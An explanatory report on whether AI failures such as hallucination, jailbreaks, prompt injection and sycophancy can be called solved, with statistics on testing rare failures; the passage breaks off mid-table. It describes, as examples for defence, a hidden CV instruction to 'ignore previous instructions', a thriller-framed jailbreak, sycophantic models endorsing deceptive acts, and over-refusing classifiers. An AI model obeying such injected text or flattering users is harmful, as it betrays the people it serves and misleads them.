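# When a persistent AI failure can be called solved

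## What could it mean to say that a model failure is solved?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do AI agents, which act for a user by reading web pages and email, running software or sending messages. Developers release new versions every few months, and some failures, including hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy, have become rarer from one version to the next but have not gone away. When a developer or a customer says that one of these failures is solved, they can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

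### The four failures

A hallucination is a confident statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of a research paper with the same title, describes asking a widely used chatbot about Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation and three dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. A model also hallucinates when it misreports a document it has been given. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that reports the Eiffel Tower's height as 1,083 metres when its source puts it at 330 metres (1,083 feet).

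Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, excludes false answers that match the model's training data, because the model has reproduced what it learned. The user still gets a false answer. Brunello notes that the field still lacks an undisputed, measurable definition, so a developer could report fewer hallucinations by counting differently.

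A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model is supposed to refuse. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses instructions for building weapons as its example. A model might refuse a direct request for such instructions but write them when the user asks for them as dialogue in a thriller.

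In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview.

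Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. Earlier research mostly measured factual sycophancy, such as a model confirming that Nice is the capital of France, an example from the news site The Decoder. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to what people have done. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Cheng gives the everyday example of a chatbot that tells users whatever code or writing they share is amazing.

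### Why these are not ordinary bugs

In the textbook case of software repair, a programmer reproduces the fault, finds the lines of code that cause it and changes them. SQL injection, a security flaw nearly 30 years old, can be repaired this way. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats that text as a command. David C explains that a language model doesn't separate the two, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated for that reason, and OpenAI has also said that it may never be solved.

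Three features of language models get in the way of an ordinary repair, and the most familiar, variation from one run to the next, is the easiest to remove. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in Queens, New York, and eight in New York City. Both are true, so the variation did no harm here, but it shows why one clean rerun of a prompt that used to fail is weak evidence of a repair. The team traced the differences to the way the load on a server alters the order of its arithmetic. When they kept that order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed the system, and in a test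 with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Making a model repeatable does not narrow the range of things people can type into it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompts were identical and 57% when they were slightly changed. These figures count differences in wording, many of which will have been harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A chatbot that accepts any text works in such a setting.

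A model's tendency to invent a dissertation title comes from numerical parameters adjusted during training on enormous amounts of text, not from a line of code that a programmer wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that models will make some errors after this first stage of training. To reduce a behaviour, developers train the model further on examples of better behaviour or add filters and checks around it. Either step changes how likely the failure is across a wide range of inputs, including ones nobody considered, and developers learn by how much only from testing.

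### Four claims behind one word

Suppose the company selling the recruiting software receives a complaint about the CV with the hidden text, works on it and reports that the problem is solved. The company could mean any of four things by "solved".

The weakest claim is a repair claim, meaning that the reported case no longer produces the failure. The company can support it by running the same CV through the software again, preferably many times.

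A rate claim is that the failure is now rarer than a stated limit, for example that fewer than one in 1,000 doctored CVs changes a score. To support it, the company needs a definition of the failure and a sample of CVs that resembles what applicants will send. Developers often make vaguer claims. OpenAI, for example, wrote that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations but that they still occurred, which describes an improvement without giving a limit on the rate.

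A use claim is a claim that the failure no longer matters in a stated use. If a recruiter reads every CV that the software recommends before inviting anyone, a doctored CV wastes a few minutes of the recruiter's time, unless it has displaced an honest candidate from the list. The claim does not hold for a customer who lets the software send the invitations.

An impossibility claim is a claim that the failure cannot happen, for example that no text in any CV can redirect the software. Parameterised queries justify this kind of claim for databases because they make the system treat input as data, not as part of a command. No number of passed tests can justify it for a model that accepts any text.

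Suppose the company's repair is a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Its engineers rerun the offending CV and see that the trick fails, and the company announces that it has fixed the prompt injection problem. The engineers have good evidence for the repair claim. But a customer reads the announcement as an impossibility claim, stops checking the recommended CVs and lets the software invite candidates automatically. The next applicant words the hidden instruction differently and gets an interview, even though nobody has lied. David C warns against this kind of filter because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how they reduce it.

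The same confusion occurs with ordinary software. *PatchBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents repair security flaws in programs. Some of the agents' patches blocked the crashing input supplied with the bug report, but other inputs could still reach the same bug by a different path. A programmer who suspects this can trace the paths back to a common cause in the code and remove it, whereas a model failure may have no common cause that can be located this way.

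### Failures by chance and failures by search

What a 1% failure rate means in practice depends on whether someone is trying to cause the failure. If a model hallucinates in 1% of answers to ordinary questions, then 1,000 people who each ask one question will receive about ten false answers, and that number grows in proportion to use. If a safeguard lets through 1% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

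Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have roughly a 7% chance, so two suppliers could correctly describe the same defence as 93% effective and as 50% effective. Real attempts are not independent. A defence that blocks one wording may well block nine similar ones, which helps the defender. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, and once a wording works, it can be reused or shared, so the average over all attempts hardly matters.

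The same caution applies to trends. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the success rates of prompt-injection attacks fell over time. A lower success rate per attempt means that an attacker needs more attempts on average to succeed. Whether it also means fewer successful attacks depends on how much effort each attempt takes, and an attempt against a chatbot may take almost none.

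Hallucination is mostly a chance failure, while people search for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Sycophancy is harder to place. A user who keeps rewording a question until the model agrees is running a search, though an innocent one, and will tend to find wording that produces agreement. Testers need different methods for chance failures and for searches. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) separates tests that vary inputs as ordinary use does, through paraphrases, formatting changes or software timeouts, from adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to defeat the controls. A good result on the first kind of test is weak evidence about how a system will do on the second.

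### Four criteria and a condition

Rate, severity, context and detectability are the criteria by which a claim that a failure is solved can stand or fall.

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the failure still occurs. It means little unless we know which cases were tested and, if someone was trying to cause the failure, how many attempts they had.

Severity is how much harm the remaining failures do. Pan and colleagues combine it with the failure rate to estimate risk as R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation], the probability of a failure times the average harm when one happens. They add that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an average over a modest number of cases can easily miss the catastrophic ones.

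Context means the users, tasks, tools and checks around the model in actual use. It can establish that a failure is not solved, as well as that it is. David C writes that if the remaining risk of prompt injection is unacceptable for a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model.

Detectability is the chance that a test, a monitor or a user notices the failure when it happens. Unnoticed failures do harm that nobody corrects. They are also missing from the measured failure rate, so that rate can be low either because the model rarely fails or because detection is poor.

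A fix must also not do too much harm elsewhere. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, an engineer recounts how a developer asked the AI model Claude to repair a crash in one of the firm's tools. The change stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. Similarly, a language model that refused every request would never hallucinate or be jailbroken, but it would be useless.

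A model can sometimes avoid many wrong answers, and lose few right ones, by abstaining (declining to answer when it is not sure enough). OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, and was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, and was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. Wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points, while right answers fell by only two. Even so, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

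In other comparisons, it is harder to say which model is better. Bang and colleagues drew questions from Wikipedia and counted refusals as faults, because they assumed most models had seen Wikipedia in training. Among the 2024 models they tested, Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% of the questions, answered about 12% wrongly and answered 32% correctly. GPT-4o refused 4%, answered about 43% wrongly and answered 53% correctly. Someone checking drug doses might prefer the Llama model because it gave fewer wrong answers, while someone preparing for a pub quiz might prefer GPT-4o because it gave more right ones.

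Defences against jailbreaks have the same kind of drawback. Many developers use a safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A classifier set to block more will stop more attacks, but it will probably also block more harmless requests, such as chemistry students' homework questions. This is called over-refusal, and a developer who reports a lower attack success rate without reporting over-refusal has given an incomplete result.

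## How low must the failure rate be, and how much testing can show it?

How low a failure rate has to be depends on how much people use the system and how much harm each failure does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. At a billion requests a day, a model that fails once in a million requests fails 1,000 times a day. Few people would mind 1,000 wrong film release dates, but 1,000 usable sets of weapon instructions would be a disaster.

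An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and the risk of failure builds up over those steps as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each of k independent steps fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, a task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing a failure. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per step. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will finish more tasks than the formula predicts.

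Aviation engineers already set failure limits that account for how much a system will be used. A common requirement for a critical computer system in an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft carries many such systems. An AI developer could set a limit the same way, by dividing the number of failures a year that people would accept by the number of uses a year.

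### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company with the recruiting software wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 doctored CVs changes a score. It tests n doctored CVs and no score changes. If the true failure rate is p, and the CVs are independent random draws from those that applicants will send, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

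(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be 1%, and the company needs about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion requests |
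|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a clean test of that size cannot distinguish those cases from a rate just under the limit. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to get it back to 1%. If the engineers repair that failure, they cannot claim the 1% limit again by rerunning the same 300 CVs. They need a fresh sample because they have fitted the repair to those CVs.

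Public AI safety tests are mostly too small to show low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed for 0.1%. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which gives a limit of 0.14% if the model never fails. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a well-known set of harmful requests.

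The usual formula for error bars fails when a test finds no failures. It gives the standard error of a rate r measured over n trials as √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is zero, so a clean test appears to have measured the rate perfectly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend using either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, both of which take a few lines of code. For a clean test, the Bayesian interval gives almost the same upper limit as the rule of three.

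A reader can't apply any of this to a zero reported without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results published by AI developers, and notes that a 0% reported without a count doesn't necessarily mean there were no failures. Two failures in 500 trials, for example, round to 0%. Results that included a count were still hard to compare, because OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google allowed between five and 30 attempts depending on the task. A reader can't use those numbers as n in the formula. The audit looked for documents containing zeros, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

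### When 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

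Littlewood and Strigini could assume that a tester had one program and a stream of different inputs. Today's testers often produce inputs by varying a template, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less precise this makes test scores. The paper tested a small mathematics model on school mathematics problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

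Survey statisticians correct for this by counting n questions, in groups of m, as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu's estimate of ρ was 0.74. A tester might write 100 jailbreak prompts and have a program reword each one to make ten versions. If jailbreaks behaved like Qiu's problems, the 1,000 prompts would count as about 130, and a test with no failures would support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 2.3% instead of 0.3%. With ρ at 0.1, the limit would be about 0.6%. The tester has to estimate ρ from earlier results, because a test without failures has no variation to measure. Qiu found that a modest amount of earlier data predicted the loss of precision well when the score was the average over single attempts.

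Rerunning the same prompts is no substitute for testing new ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports three runs of each safety prompt on several models. No failures occurred in 82% of the prompt-model pairs, while a small number of pairs produced most of the failures, and some of those failed in all three runs. Three clean runs are weak evidence even about a single prompt, since by the formula above its failure rate could still be 63%. If the claim is about prompts in general, 100 prompts with 30 runs each do not count as 3,000 independent trials. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, repeating each question removes at most two-thirds of the variance in the score. The rest comes from the choice of questions.

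The test prompts may also not resemble real use, which is harder to correct. Miller's method treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population, and its error bars apply only to that population. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. An operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, so a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. Few public tests are random samples of what users ask. With jailbreaks, there may be no stable population to sample, because attackers change their prompts in response to the defence. This is one reason testers also measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

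Developers and customers should therefore be wary of small improvements between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Miller recommends asking both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise without extra testing.

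### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. A tester would wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

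They then examined two ways to avoid such long testing. The first was to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. The extended curve implied that reaching the required rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The second was redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail independently on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, two programs fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester would still have to observe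 the whole system for just as long.

The argument about redundancy applies to layered defences against jailbreaks, so a developer has to test the layers together. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a safety classifier misses 1%, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000 only when the two fail independently. A request in an obscure code could get past both for the same reason, and in the worst case the combined rate is still 1%.

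Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how likely a system is to keep working after a long run without failures. If an observer knows only that the system has worked for a time t<sub>0</sub>, the chance that it will work for a further time t is t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t). After a million requests without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 50%. To be 95% confident of the next million, the observer would need to have seen 19 million without a failure.

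They also explained why a failure can keep getting rarer without disappearing. Common faults show up first and get fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In the records of one military command system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

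Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Language models have some of the same advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so three million trials are feasible. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had moved the limit for software in general. They added that doubt then shifts to whether the test setup is sound and recognises a failure when one occurs. This is a serious concern when another AI model has to grade three million answers. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed number below which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence there is.

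Three billion trials would be hard to run before release, though a popular chatbot gets that many requests in a few days. The developer can learn the failure rate from use if a single failure is tolerable, but otherwise that evidence arrives too late.

### Evidence from outside the test

One reply to the 1993 argument is that engineers rarely begin in complete ignorance. Suppose that before testing they have good reason to give a component a 50% chance of being perfect, and that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 uses. A faulty version would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so if the component passes them all, the probability that it is perfect rises to 95%. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a million uses, it would almost certainly pass too, so the probability would stay at about 50%.

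The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, and people can choose convenient ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method that guards against this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever starting point consistent with them gives the least confidence after the tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this caution can mean that further failure-free runs eventually lower the assessor's confidence. This can happen when the earlier evidence is weak and the runs may depend on one another, because a long record without failures may mean only that the tests were alike.

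Language models have little chance of being perfect, in the sense of never failing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if software has never failed, its chance of working without failure for any number of future uses is at least the probability that it is perfect. Once it has failed, that chance falls towards zero as the number of uses grows. Hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy have all occurred many times, and there is little reason to start by assuming a 50% chance that a new version trained in much the same way is perfect. A development method's past success is also limited evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11 in 12.

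A more promising reply is to change the design so that safety does not depend on a rate nobody can measure. Johnson and Butler proposed this approach for aircraft computers in *Design for Validation*. The recruiting company could remove the model's ability to send invitations and have a short, ordinary program send each one only after a recruiter approves it. The claim that hidden text cannot trigger an invitation without a recruiter's approval would then depend on a program short enough to check line by line. Hidden text could still fool the model into giving a bad CV a high score, so the design prevents one consequence of the failure without lowering its rate.

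*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that certifiers often respond to this difficulty by checking whether a developer followed good practice. They called this reasonable in principle but found little hard evidence of how much good practice improves the chances of success.

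### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to get more information out of each test prompt. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful, whereas they estimated the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer. This probability can be above zero even for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. If a model answers 1,000 prompts once each and none of the answers is harmful, a few of those prompts may still have, say, a one in 500 chance of producing a harmful answer.

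The researchers take the ten prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer and convert each one's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the prompts' rarity, so the researchers fit that line and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, they can measure how the probability rises from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%, then predict it for the worst 0.001%, which a deployment with 100,000 prompts would be expected to include. They can then combine the predicted probabilities into the chance of at least one harmful answer, 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>), which is the earlier formula for repeated tries with a different rate for each prompt.

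To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

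Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has yet seen, but a limit usually needs more precision. A forecast of 1,000 failures a day could mean 100 or 10,000. The researchers tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a billion requests is a million times more than 1,000 prompts. They also assumed that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. Butler and Finelli's warning that a curve fitting the observable range may bend beyond it applies here too. The method seems most useful for warning of failures. If it predicts failures at the expected volume, the developer has a reason to delay release, but a reassuring forecast is much weaker evidence that release is safe.

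### What an average hides

Even an accurate average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

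The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right on all 16 tries, four per question. The same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models on single tries became large on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

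Some of that drop is expected because all 16 tries must be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if every try were independent, it would get all 16 right in about 70% of families. It got all 16 right in 92.4%, close to the 91.5% expected if it always passed or always failed a given question. Almost all its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

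A model's failure on one question did little to predict its failure on closely related ones. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20, far below the 0.74 that Qiu found for his mathematics templates. In most of the families where one of these models made mistakes, it made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A developer who repairs a reported failure and checks a few similar prompts could easily miss another failure.

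These figures don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. The test does show that a model can score 97% and still be unreliable on a task it appears to have mastered.

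A threshold on the average failure rate doesn't account for how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose one model fails at random on 1% of tries at every prompt, while another fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both fail on 1% of requests, so both meet a 1% threshold. A user who gets a bad answer from the first model can usually get a good one by trying again, but a user of the second will get the same failure however often they ask. Someone attempting a jailbreak needs about 100 tries on average with the first model, whatever the prompt, but can make the second fail every time after finding one of the prompts it fails on.

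A threshold that guards against both would need to specify the number of tries and apply to each kind of request separately. It should also apply to the upper limit on the failure rate, not just the measured rate. Meeting such a threshold requires more trials. A developer who runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure can claim an overall failure rate below 0.1%. If those trials are spread evenly over 20 kinds of request, each kind gets 150 trials, and the upper limit for any one kind is 2%.

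## Can hallucination be eliminated in principle?

If developers could eliminate hallucination, nobody would have to decide how low a rate is acceptable. Several researchers have tried to prove that this is possible or impossible. Some conclude that hallucination is inevitable, others that developers can avoid it or make it as rare as they like. These results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of hallucination and different assumptions about the model. They leave open how many good answers a model must give up in practice to avoid false ones.

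### Why a model that imitates text makes errors

The proof by Kalai and colleagues concerns the base model, which has gone through pretraining but not the further training that makes it a chatbot.

The proof links two tasks. One is to produce a valid statement. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if the probability that it would produce that statement is above a cutoff, and rejects it otherwise. The cutoff is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

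error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text in one respect, and is usually small for a base model. When errors far outnumber valid statements, |V|/|E| is also small, so the model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

The factor of two comes from adding up the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the errors, the model produces each of those with a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share a of its output. If the judge also wrongly rejects a share r of the true text, a model that imitates its training text well will devote about the same share of its output to statements below the cutoff. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability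 of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + r, which is twice the judge's misjudgement rate of (a + r)/2 over an even mix of true and false statements.

Whatever makes statements hard to judge therefore also makes a base model produce errors. Sometimes the model is too weak. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. A better model can remove errors like this, but not errors about facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare such facts to the birthdays of pets, which no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to tell from a photograph.

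### Facts that appear only once

People's birthdays follow no pattern either, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess. Suppose the training text states Albert Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of two other people once each, in their obituaries. Two of these ten statements, or 20%, concern someone whose birthday appears only once. This is also roughly the chance that the next birthday statement will concern someone new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

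If users ask a base model about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. If the model also gives a date as often as its training text does, it will guess on these questions, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions in this case.

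The formal result needs far more than ten statements because it subtracts several allowances from the share of facts seen once. With N training examples, the largest allowance is usually (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If the share is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The paper also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate little more than the share, so for arbitrary facts the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

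More training text helps if it covers more of the facts that people ask about. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the "missing mass", the total probability of the facts absent from its training text. One version of that result does not guarantee any hallucination once the text is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that developers could solve the problem by collecting more. The paper then strengthens the result about when a calibrated model must hallucinate.

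### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates may well be higher than the bound.

The result's most limiting assumption is calibration, which δ measures. In this proof, a calibrated model gives the statements above the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does. Pretraining tends to produce this match because it optimizes for predicting text, and if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. Later training can undo the match. OpenAI found that on multiple-choice questions, the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

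Calibration in this sense means imitating the training text, which isn't necessarily what a user wants. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the training text seldom contains a question about an obscure person's birthday followed by "I don't know". A chatbot that gives that reply whenever it is unsure departs from its training text, which makes δ large, and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

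For this reason, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A model also doesn't need to be large to recognize its limits. They point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

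### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Chatbots still guess when they could abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. Under right-or-wrong marking, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still improves its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

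They propose adding a rule to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

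If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Answering gains 0.6 points on average when that chance is 90% and loses 0.6 when it is 60%.

Applying the rule to OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, changes which model looks best. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

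| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
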